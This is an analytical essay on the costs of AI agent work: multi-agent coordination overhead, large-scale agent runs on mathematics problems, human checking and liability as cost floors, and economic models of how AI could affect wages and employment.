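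A hierarchy needs fewer links because each agent reports to only one superior. If the 100 agents include a lead that reads every update and sends back one 500-token summary, the team reads 99,000 tokens, which costs about 80 cents. But the summary leaves out details that some agents may need, and a mistake by the lead reaches everyone.

Dividing a job can also save tokens, because each agent has less earlier text to reread. In the earlier example, a 400-step job cost $21.72 and a 100-step job cost $2.43. Four agents doing 100 steps each would cost $9.72, so the team would be cheaper as long as coordination cost less than $12. This works only if each agent can do its part without reading what the others have read. A single agent can get some of the same saving by summarizing its old material.

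### Which tasks suit a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. They ran the models as single agents and in four kinds of team, for a total of 260 combinations, with the same tools, prompts and computing budget:

- In an independent team, agents work apart and a program joins their answers together.
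- In a centralized team, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralized team, agents debate as equals.
- A hybrid team has a lead but also lets the other agents talk to each other.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | about 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | about 21% (independent) |
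| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | about 56% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralized) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Teams did well at financial analysis because agents could study regulatory news, company filings and business operations separately. The steps in the Minecraft tasks had to be done in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed an agent.

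The poor results of independent teams are weak evidence about how well repeated attempts work, because the program that joined their answers didn't select the best one. A correct answer could end up next to several wrong ones.

Averaged over all six benchmarks, most teams of agents did about as well as a single agent but took far more turns (rounds of reasoning and response).

| Structure | Success rate | Turns per task | Success per token (one agent = 1) |
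|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 0.63 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 26.1 | 0.35 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 27.7 | 0.32 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 0.20 |

Measured in turns, the overhead ranges from 58 percent for independent teams to 515 percent for hybrid teams. The overhead in tokens is less clear. Kim and colleagues say they gave every structure the same budget of reasoning tokens, yet centralized teams had a third of a single agent's success per token at almost the same success rate. Both can be true only if success per token counts tokens that the budget left out, such as those used for messages and repeated reading. In that case, centralized teams used about three times as many tokens as a single agent.

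Kim and colleagues also estimate that the number of turns grows as team size to roughly the 1.72 power, so doubling a team multiplies its turns by about 3.3. However, they fitted this curve to averages across different team structures. Three-agent teams took from 11 to 26 turns depending on how they communicated, so part of the apparent effect of size may come from structure. They tested teams of up to nine agents, and with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, performance peaked at seven.

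One study suggests that adding agents may stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, since a strong agent leaves less room for improvement, but office work is an exception in the study's data. Because the study used only six benchmarks, it presents the statistical relationship behind the rule as a pattern, not a confirmed effect.

### Better coordination or more tokens

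A team of agents can outperform a single agent simply by spending more. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a research project and sends several subagents to search at the same time. It reports that a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on the company's internal research test. For instance, the team found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent failed at this task because it searched for them one after another.

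Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, or almost 4 times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that the main advantage of a team is that it can put enough tokens into a hard problem.

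Early versions of Anthropic's research system wasted work by launching 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The lead agent also had to wait for the slowest subagent in each batch. But running subagents and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90 percent on complex questions. Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for teams of agents because fewer parts of it can be done at the same time than in research.

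*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. The agent and each team had the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. This was meant to separate the effect of coordination from the effect of using more tokens. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 39.0 percent of questions correctly, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. Teams that debated scored 38.0 percent, and teams that worked in sequence 37.6 percent.

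Repeated attempts did worst, at about 31 percent. Several agents split a budget of 500 tokens and a judge picked one answer, so each attempt had fewer tokens to reason with. A buyer with a fixed budget may therefore do better by letting one model reason for longer.

Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a result from information theory. If Y is the correct answer, C is everything one agent can see and M is the messages agents make from it, then

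I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the text it summarizes. But this assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of C. When a text is so long or cluttered that the agent overlooks important facts, a team that divides the reading may do better. Anthropic's research tasks were often of this kind, so the two sets of results are compatible.

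Teams did better than single agents, however, when the budget was only 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored higher in some teams than alone, but Tran and Kiela found that Google's service didn't enforce the token budget reliably, which can inflate teams' scores. The comparison also favors teams because the budget covers only thinking tokens, not the tokens agents read in prompts and messages.

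Counting tokens per agent can make a large team look cheaper than it is. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that agents building applications use the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. But the buyer pays for the whole team's tokens. If going from four agents to eight cut each agent's use from 100,000 tokens to 80,000, the total would still rise from 400,000 to 640,000.

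### When a team pays for itself

In the first section's example, an attempt without coordination costs $25.56, of which $5.56 is computing and $20 is checking. If checking still costs $20, a team that uses 3.75 times as many tokens, the ratio in Anthropic's figures, costs $40.83 per attempt. Its acceptance rate therefore has to be 60 percent higher for the cost per accepted task to stay the same.

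| Buyers accept | Cost per accepted task |
|---|---|
| 35% of one agent's attempts | $73 |
| 66.5% of the team's attempts (a 90% improvement) | $61 |
| 70% of one agent's attempts | $37 |
| 100% of the team's attempts | $41 |

A team of agents is cheaper than a single agent when the single agent usually fails. When the single agent succeeds 70 percent of the time, even a team that always succeeds costs more. Higher checking costs favor the team, because checking an attempt costs the same $20 whether a team or a single agent made it. If checking were free, the team's acceptance rate would have to be 3.75 times the single agent's to match its cost.

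### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. The agents proved that a fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time, even if its initial motion and the outside force on it are smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the agents found the proof in 88 hours and that GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

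OpenAI combined all three ways of using extra agents. It assigned separate groups to several famous problems and gave groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes question, some to prove and some to disprove. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem on fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later, it used its coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

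The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. On average, each agent sent roughly 270 messages, or three an hour, which is about one for every 48,000 tokens it wrote. Since 10,000 agents form almost 50 million pairs, most pairs can't have exchanged a message. Communicating so little may explain how the team made progress despite being more than a thousand times larger than any that Kim and colleagues tested.

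OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), though OpenAI's own account doesn't give a dollar figure. Willison calculates that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's list price. By the same method, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. Both estimates leave out the cost of the text the agents read, and the real cost of running OpenAI's unreleased model is unknown.

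Running 10,000 agents for 88 hours adds up to about a century of work for one agent. Even if a single agent could have avoided nine-tenths of that work, it would have needed about ten years. On a job that large, a team can be worth paying for even if it wastes most of its tokens. A smaller team might have found the proof with fewer tokens, but OpenAI didn't report a comparison, and it switched to a better version of the model partway through.

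### Four thousand problems, mostly one prompt each

A month later, OpenAI used the same line of internal models in almost the opposite way. It gave its model about 4,000 open problems, according to its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, or 9.3 percent. Most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent, Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

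OpenAI put the computing used per result at an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole run cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. OpenAI counts 63 percent of the results as full solutions, so the cost per full solution would be about $1,700 to $17,000.

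In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* priced the tokens needed to find an earlier batch of ten results at roughly $2,000, or $200 each. That calculation used the prices of the cheaper Sol model, although an internal version of Astra found the results. At Astra's launch price, which was 2.5 times as high, each result would have cost about $500. The calculation probably leaves out the cost of problems that the model tried and failed to solve.

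The 9.3 percent success rate is an average over problems of very different difficulty, so it should not be treated as q = 0.1 in the formula for repeated attempts. The first prompt already solved many of the easiest problems, so a second prompt would probably solve less than 9.3 percent of the remaining 3,628. Predicting how many would require knowing how often a second attempt succeeds where the first failed.

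At Astra's list price, the Navier–Stokes proof cost roughly 600 to 6,000 times as much as an average result from the later run. Much of that difference reflects the difficulty of the problem, and some may reflect OpenAI's hurry. A lab that works through a fixed list of problems, starting with the easy ones, will face a rising marginal cost even if chip and token prices stay the same. A firm that uses agents to answer customers won't face that increase as long as the customers' questions don't get harder.

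## Human checking, rework and liability

Ten thousand agents can write far more than the people who ordered the work can read. In the first section's illustrative task, one attempt costs $8.33 in computing and $20 for 15 minutes of a checker's time. The table shows what an accepted task costs if only computing gets cheaper.

| Computing per attempt | Checking per attempt | Cost per accepted task | Checking's share |
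|---|---|---|---|
| $8.33 | $20 | $40.48 | 71% |
| $0.83 | $20 | $29.76 | 96% |
| $0.08 | $20 | $28.69 | 99.6% |

The first tenfold drop in computing costs saves almost $11 per accepted task, and the second saves about $1. Once computing costs 83 cents, halving the checking time would save $14, while making computing free would save little more than $1.

Checking capacity is also harder to expand than computing capacity. At an acceptance rate of 70 percent, a million accepted tasks a year need about 357,000 hours of checking, or roughly 200 full-time reviewers. Ten million accepted tasks need about 2,000 reviewers. A firm that pays enough can rent ten times as many chips within months, but an experienced accountant or engineer takes years to train.

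### Code review after firms adopted AI

Programmers usually have a colleague review a proposed change, called a pull request, before they merge it into the shared program. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), a review of 67 sources, cites usage data on more than 10,000 developers. As these developers adopted AI, they merged 98 percent more pull requests and review time rose 91 percent, but their organizations delivered software no faster.

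If the 91 percent refers to total review time, the time spent reviewing each pull request fell slightly, so the cost of checking a change stayed about the same. If it refers to time per pull request, total review time almost quadrupled. Some of that time may have been waiting, which delays a project but doesn't add to reviewers' wages. The flat delivery figures suggest that reviewers had become the bottleneck, although the extra changes may also have been smaller or less useful.

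Individual developers often save time with AI. Farrag cites a Google trial in which developers worked 21 percent faster and a GitHub study that found a gain of about 55 percent, though GitHub sells the tool it tested. But in a METR trial, 16 experienced developers were 19 percent slower with AI after predicting that they would be 24 percent faster. Farrag's explanation is that in a large, established program, checking the AI's code can take longer than writing it by hand.

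Faults that reviewers miss create work later. Google's 2024 report on software delivery associated a 25 percent increase in AI adoption with a 7.2 percent fall in release stability, even though code quality improved by 3.4 percent. GitClear, a firm that analyzes code, studied 153 million changed lines and projected that the amount of code programmers rewrite or remove within two weeks would double by 2024.

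Most of these results come from older tools, and today's agents can complete much longer tasks. The usage data and Google's report also can't rule out other causes, such as hurried teams being quicker to adopt AI. These results show that time spent on review can offset a large gain in output, but they are a poor guide to how much it does so now.

### Work that is almost good enough

Epoch AI has tested how much correction current models' work needs on tasks its own staff do. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model had its own workspace, about the same background information as a new employee, one attempt and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

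The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements Epoch AI sets for employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI says it would have rejected or revised all of the models' outputs if an employee had submitted them. All six models also fell short in the November round, where Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent.

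A model that scores 82 percent can save much less than 82 percent of the labor, because someone has to review and fix its work. Suppose an employee needs eight hours to do a task and one hour to review the AI's version. If fixing the missing 18 percent takes 18 percent of the eight hours, the employee spends about 2.4 hours on review and repairs and saves 5.6. If the AI's version meets the easy requirements but misses the hard ones, the repairs might take six hours, and the employee saves only one.

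One of the October failures shows why repairs can take so long. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. An employee who read only the report could easily have believed it. Someone had to examine how the experiment worked to find the mistake, and correcting it meant running the experiment again.

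A firm can also discard a failed result and generate another. In the illustrative task, a replacement costs about $40 on average, as much as half an hour of the checker's time, so any repair that takes longer costs more than a replacement. If computing costs fall tenfold, the break-even repair time drops to 22 minutes. Cheaper computing therefore favors retries, as long as the next attempt is unlikely to repeat the mistake.

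*SDAD* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) includes a repair multiplier in its model of software costs and recommends writing a precise specification before agents start. This moves some human work from the end of the job to the beginning. It saves time if an hour spent on the specification prevents more than an hour of repairs, a claim the paper supports more with argument than with measurement.

Checking can become much cheaper when a model gets good enough. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A person can also see at a glance whether a simple chart is right, which is rarely true of an experiment.

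### Ideas waiting for experiments

Checking a scientific hypothesis can take months in a laboratory. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. More said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown than said it had shrunk. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) puts the share whose backlog had grown at nearly half.

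A longer backlog doesn't prove that testing has become more expensive. A lab that used to have ten ideas a month and test five might now have 30 and test eight. Its backlog grows faster, but it also tests more ideas. The survey does suggest that many labs can now produce ideas faster than they can test them. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* draws the same contrast from the study. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders and policymakers.

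Suppose a hypothesis costs $500 to develop and $5,000 to test. If AI cuts the development cost to $5, the total falls by only 9 percent. AI could save much more by choosing better hypotheses. If it also raised the share that survive testing from one in ten to one in five, the cost of each confirmed result would fall from $55,000 to about $25,000.

Nearly half of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its outputs, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). For someone with the average saving, that is at least 1.7 hours a week. These are the scientists' own estimates, and people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. The developers in METR's trial still believed afterwards that AI had made them faster, although it had slowed them down.

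### When a machine can check the work

Mathematicians can largely avoid this problem by having a computer check proofs written in Lean. About 45 percent of the mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean proofs, according to a November post by the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics.

The rest need expert readers. By the earlier estimate, a result from that release cost OpenAI about $1,100 to $11,000 in computing. Paying a mathematician $80 an hour to check one for 40 hours would add $3,200. Writing a proof in Lean, as GPT-6 Astra did for Navier–Stokes, replaces most of this labor with computing, which keeps getting cheaper.

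People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. In November, physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces inside atomic nuclei. Linford reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026) that the written proof was 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI had not released it. At four pages an hour, one reader would need about 290 hours to read it. Checking the formal definitions and final statement also takes expertise, but requires far less reading.

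Few other jobs have such a complete definition of a correct answer. Software tests come closest, though they catch only the faults their writers thought to look for. Farrag describes a system that turns written specifications into tests. Its developers planted faults in four areas, and the tests caught 86 to 100 percent of them, depending on the area. Real faults may be harder to catch, and tests of this kind cannot show that the specification itself is correct.

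AI can review work that has no formal definition of success, but little public evidence shows how often it is wrong about ordinary office work. In Epoch AI's November test, models tended to prefer their own output to better work by people. Mercor, a company that tests AI agents on professional tasks, had to adjust its AI judge to stop it from rewarding answers that included many guesses, and its researchers labeled 1,407 grading decisions by hand to do this (Mercor, 2026).

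To see why error rates matter, suppose an AI reviewer costs $1 per attempt and passes 90 percent of good attempts and 20 percent of bad ones. The table assumes a human checker never makes a mistake.

| Who checks | Cost per correct task | Wrong results among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A person | $40 | none |
| The AI, then a person | $37 | none |
| The AI alone | $15 | 8.7% |

Using the AI as a first filter saves little, because a person still spends 15 minutes on everything it passes. Most of the saving comes from removing the person, but then about one in every 11 or 12 accepted results is wrong. The person is worth keeping if a wrong result would cost the firm more than about $230 on average.

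### Liability as a floor under cost

Some mistakes cost far more than $230. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, a client asked whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that she could claim a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit on either date. But it didn't mention that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027, which could cost her $37,500 at a 15 percent tax rate. A reviewer who checked only what the agent wrote would have missed this omission.

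The full cost of a task is therefore C + dL, where C is the cost of producing and checking it, d is the chance that an accepted result causes a loss, and L is the size of the loss. *The Headless Firm* argues that the expected loss, dL, sets a minimum cost for consequential actions. For example, an agent might use 10 cents of computing to make a payment, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of irreversibly sending $20,000 to the wrong account. The expected loss is $2 per payment, so even free computing would reduce the full cost by only about 5 percent.

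The argument is sound for a given error rate, but the $2 floor can change. It would halve if the model made half as many mistakes or if a rule limited payments to $10,000. If a clerk would misdirect as many payments as the model, the firm would bear the $2 with either one, so that cost doesn't affect the choice between them.

If payments are equally large and equally risky, doubling their number doubles the total expected loss but leaves the expected loss per payment at $2. If errors are also independent, higher volume makes the loss per payment more predictable. A firm making a million payments expects about 100 mistakes and will usually have between 80 and 120, so it can budget for them or insure against them cheaply.

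However, copies of one model can all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a shared flaw misdirects all one million payments. The average loss is still $2 per payment, but the possible loss is now $20 billion. An insurer would charge much more than the average loss, and the extra charge per payment would probably grow with volume. A firm without insurance might ignore most of the risk, because it can't lose more than it owns. If it is worth $50 million, its own expected loss is half a cent per payment, and the people whose money was misdirected bear the rest.

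### How checking costs change with volume

*The Headless Firm* predicts that the cost of coordinating and verifying work will stay roughly constant per task as more AI providers join the market. Its model assumes that providers connect through shared standards and that the cost of checking a task grows more slowly than the number of providers working on it. The second assumption is likely to hold only if firms can reuse their tests. If a checker has to examine how each provider's work affects every other's, going from four providers to eight raises the number of pairs to check from 6 to 28. The paper's two authors founded a company that builds infrastructure for AI agents, and the prediction is still largely untested. The code review data would fit the prediction if the 91 percent refers to total review time.

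When firms can reuse a check, its cost per task falls with volume. If each of Mercor's 1,407 decisions took five minutes to label, labeling them all would cost about $9,400 at $80 an hour. That would add $9.40 per task if the judge graded 1,000 tasks, but about 1 cent if it graded a million.

Checking a sample has the same effect. To measure an error rate of about 5 percent to within one percentage point, a firm needs to check roughly 1,800 results, whether it has 10,000 or a million. At $20 per check, that costs $3.60 per result for 10,000 results and less than 4 cents per result for a million. But checking a sample shows how often the AI is wrong without finding most of the mistakes, so it suits product descriptions better than tax advice, where a single mistake can do more harm.

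When a person has to check every result, the cost per task stays flat for a single firm that can hire reviewers at the going wage, but it rises if many firms need the same experts at once. If demand for checking doubles, the $40 task would cost $46 with a supply elasticity of 4 and $69 with an elasticity of 1. The supply of experts could stay tight for years if AI takes over the junior work that used to train them. Farrag warns of this problem in software.

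The cost also rises if firms move on to more specialized work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who used ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

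A firm that runs short of checkers may check less, which makes AI labor look cheaper until an error causes a failure. Bank executives and the National Security Agency privately told Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found software flaws had caused recent outages, according to *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* (Linford, 2026). AI had made the flaws cheap to find, but a bank still had to test each fix on its own systems before relying on it.

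## What each cost curve implies for human wages and work

If AI can do an accepted task for C and a person does q such tasks an hour, AI can do an hour of that person's work for qC. An employer with access to the AI has no reason to pay the person more than that, so qC is the hourly wage ceiling. At the $40 cost in the first section's example, the ceiling is $40 an hour for someone who needs an hour per task and $20 for someone who needs two.

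The ceiling applies to everything the employer spends on the worker. If taxes, benefits and office space add 30 percent to the wage, a $40 ceiling allows a wage of about $31. Banerjee and colleagues also adjust the costs of AI and human labor for risk, counting unreliable work, broken rules and damage to the firm's reputation for AI, and mistakes, absences and resignations for people. If AI's failures cost the employer $5 more per task than a person's do, the ceiling rises to $45.

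In the example, an accepted task costs $11.90 in computing and takes 21 minutes of checking, including failed attempts. If the checker earns $80 an hour, checking makes up about 70 percent of the $40 total. Esposito and Zhang assume instead that checkers earn the same wage as the workers AI replaces, which changes the wage at which AI becomes cheaper. If a person needs an hour to do the task, AI saves 39 minutes of labor, so under their assumption it is cheaper at any wage above about $18.50 an hour.

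| Time a person needs | Ceiling if checkers earn $80 an hour | Ceiling if checkers and workers earn the same |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $20 | $7 |
| 1 hour | $40 | $19 |
| 30 minutes | $81 | $83 |
| 20 minutes | $121 | none |

The last row has no ceiling in the third column because checking the AI's work takes longer than doing the task by hand.

The ceiling limits what people can earn by doing a particular task themselves. They can still earn more by checking the AI's work or moving to another job. If checking takes 21 minutes per task, a firm that used to spend an hour of labor on each task needs nearly three times as many tasks to keep the same number of people busy. Whether people lose work therefore depends partly on how many more tasks buyers order when the price falls.

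### Falling, flat and rising costs

If checkers still earn $80 an hour, cheaper computing can't lower the wage ceiling for one-hour tasks much below $30. If checkers earn no more than the workers, a tenfold drop in the cost of computing lowers the ceiling from $18.50 to $1.85. Hardly anyone would then do the task by hand, and people's pay would depend on the demand for checking and for other work.

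If C stays flat at $40, AI limits future raises before it threatens current pay. A worker who costs $30 an hour and gets 3 percent more each year reaches the $40 ceiling in about ten years.

If the cost of AI labor rises with quantity, AI and people can share a market. Suppose buyers want 100 million one-hour tasks a year, and the workers could earn $60 an hour elsewhere. AI does the first task for $20, and its cost per task rises by 50 cents with each additional million. AI does 80 million tasks before its cost reaches $60, and people do the other 20 million. If better chips and models then halve the cost at every quantity, the cost still rises with quantity but reaches only $35 at 100 million tasks. AI can then do all of them, and anyone who stays in the occupation has to accept less than $35 an hour.

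Esposito and Zhang's supply curve, X = κp^η, shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the amount of computing people use, X, triples while the infrastructure, κ, grows 2.5-fold. With an elasticity η of 1, the price p rises by 3/2.5, or 20 percent. If each task needs a fifth as much computing as before, its computing cost falls 76 percent, to 1.2/5 of what it was. The tripled computing completes 15 times as many tasks.

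| Supply elasticity | Price of computing | Computing cost per task | Accepted task, from $40 to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +5% | −79% | $31 |
| 1 | +20% | −76% | $31 |
| 0.25 | +107% | −59% | $34 |

Scarcity would cancel the whole efficiency gain only if the price of computing rose fivefold. That would take a 12.5-fold increase in use with an elasticity of 1, or a 3.7-fold increase with an elasticity of 0.25. A steep enough curve can therefore keep the ceiling from falling for a while, but only if demand for computing keeps growing much faster than the infrastructure.

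### Why job losses can come before job creation

A company that answers support tickets can cut working hours as soon as AI can answer some of the tickets. Increasing sales takes longer because the company has to find customers, and a new company also has to develop a product before it can hire anyone to run it. Esposito and Zhang build these delays into a model in which computing becomes 50 percent more efficient and starting a new project takes 25 percent less of a founder's effort.

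| | Efficiency gain arrives at once | Gain spreads over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in paid hours | 4.6%, immediately | 0.23%, after 3.8 years |
| Largest fall in real wages | 9.2% | 0.1% |
| Paid hours recover after | 3.0 years | 6.8 years |
| Paid hours after 15 years | +0.32% | +0.32% |

If sales of existing products could expand instantly, even a sudden gain would cut hours by only 0.07 percent. The large early loss comes from the delay in expanding sales.

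Through the first quarter of 2026, American industries more exposed to language models had neither lost nor created noticeably more jobs than others. Esposito and Zhang point out that their model predicts this if AI spreads slowly, but a theory in which AI has no effect on employment would predict it too. Official statistics also record founders and contractors late. If the delay averages one to three years, the 0.23 percent dip would look like a loss of 0.6 to 1.0 percent.

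The recovery is less certain than the timing. A single 50 percent improvement is small compared with the annual price declines in earlier sections, and every task in the model needs a fixed amount of human checking, so AI can never complete a task without people. The long-run result also depends on how much less people choose to work as their incomes rise. In the version where products expand instantly, paid hours end up 2.3 percent higher if people don't respond this way and 0.6 percent lower if they respond strongly.

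### Comparative advantage when computing is scarce

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. His argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains when each producer does the work for which it gives up the least. For example, a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires a secretary, because typing would take time away from deals.

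In Smith's main example, a unit of computing can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while a human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. Using the computing for medicine would produce $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so it goes to engineering and the doctor keeps her job.

This works only if the last unit of computing is still worth about $2,000. In the example, a fifth of a unit provides as much medical value as the doctor does in an appointment, so she can charge at most a fifth of the price of a unit. At $2,000 a unit, that limit is $400, and she can charge the full $200. If computing became plentiful enough for the price to fall to $500, she could charge at most $100, and at $50 only $10. She would have a comparative advantage in medicine at all of these prices.

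Smith replies that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI and keeps its best uses valuable. But the price of computing depends on the least valuable use that still gets computing, and that value usually falls as supply grows. For the price to hold, new uses would have to appear as fast as new chips. Even then, better models could lower the ceiling on the doctor's wage by doing the same work with less computing. In 2026, for instance, chip rents rose while the computing needed for a given level of ability was falling.

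In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo raises a related objection, treating AI as a very large country that trades with a small one. In such trade, the large country can make both goods and set their relative price. If only people did some essential kind of work, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would hold back the whole economy. It would therefore eventually become worthwhile to use computing for that work too. Smith's conclusion is sound while computing is scarce relative to human labor, but it weakens as computing becomes abundant.

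### Pay tied to the computing that would replace a person

Restrepo's model describes an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means that AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing. In the long run, the real wage of someone whose work AI also does is

wage = A × CEU

CEU is the computing needed to do an hour of a person's work, measured on the most demanding task that person can do. A is the extra output the economy gets from one more unit of computing. Multiplying the two gives the wage ceiling in goods instead of dollars.

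Cheap AI doesn't necessarily make workers poor, because prices can fall along with wages. Suppose AI lowers the cost of everything by 90 percent, including legal work. The most a lawyer can charge falls from $200 an hour to $20, but $20 now buys what $200 used to. The lawyer is worse off if AI cuts only the cost of legal work, and better off if legal work stays expensive while everything else gets cheaper.

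Some work may stay with people because the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo suggests hospitality, crafts and live performance as examples. But pay for this work has to stay below the cost of having AI do it, or employers would switch.

Total wages in Restrepo's model never fall below their level before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines sending a cross-section of workers to a zone without AGI, where they could produce and earn as much as before. If they earned less in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible if markets already use everyone efficiently. The proof covers workers as a group, so wages in some occupations can still fall sharply. It also requires that people and computing be the only scarce resources, because workers in the zone would otherwise have to compete with the AGI economy for land and energy.

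Labor's share of income nevertheless falls toward zero, because computing keeps growing and the amount of human labor doesn't. Restrepo puts the world's computing at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. On those figures, eight billion brains have roughly 80,000 to 8 million times the computing power of all computers. If computing keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will match the brains' total in about 12 to 17 years. From then on, labor would receive at most half of all income in the model's long-run economy. The date is very uncertain, because AI may need much more or much less computation than a brain to do the same work.

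How wages change as AI spreads depends on what limits AI. If the limit is computing, employers automate work gradually and wages change smoothly. If computing is plentiful and the limit is know-how, each breakthrough can cause pay to fall suddenly. A steep supply curve for chips would therefore give workers time to adjust, though their pay would end up tied to the cost of computing in either case.

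### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy that builds more machines while machines learn to do more tasks. People and machines are interchangeable on tasks that machines can do, and only people can do the rest. Because production needs every kind of task, more machines raise the value of the remaining human work.

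Wages collapse when the share of tasks machines can do exceeds K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital, such as chips, robots and factories, and L is the amount of labor. There are then too many workers for the remaining human tasks, so some have to do work that machines can also do, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labor, which puts the threshold at 82 percent. The table applies their formulas, with the initial wage set to 100.

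| Tasks machines can do | Wage if capital stays the same | Wage if capital doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | 100 | 146 |
| 75% | 65 | 146 |
| 85% | 36 | 79 |
| 95% | 36 | 36 |

The same advance in AI can therefore raise or lower wages, depending on how much equipment the economy adds. Their simulations show four ways the race could go:

- If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows about 2 percent a year and wages rise with it.
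- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete.
- If full automation takes five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves many hard tasks for people, wages collapse but start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up.

Wages hold up only if heavy investment makes machine labor cheap before machines can do nearly everything. Korinek and Suh's model probably exaggerates the collapse in wages, because it assumes that machines never get better at a task after taking it over. When Korinek and Suh let automation speed up innovation as well, wages and the returns to capital both benefit.

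### Work that only people can do

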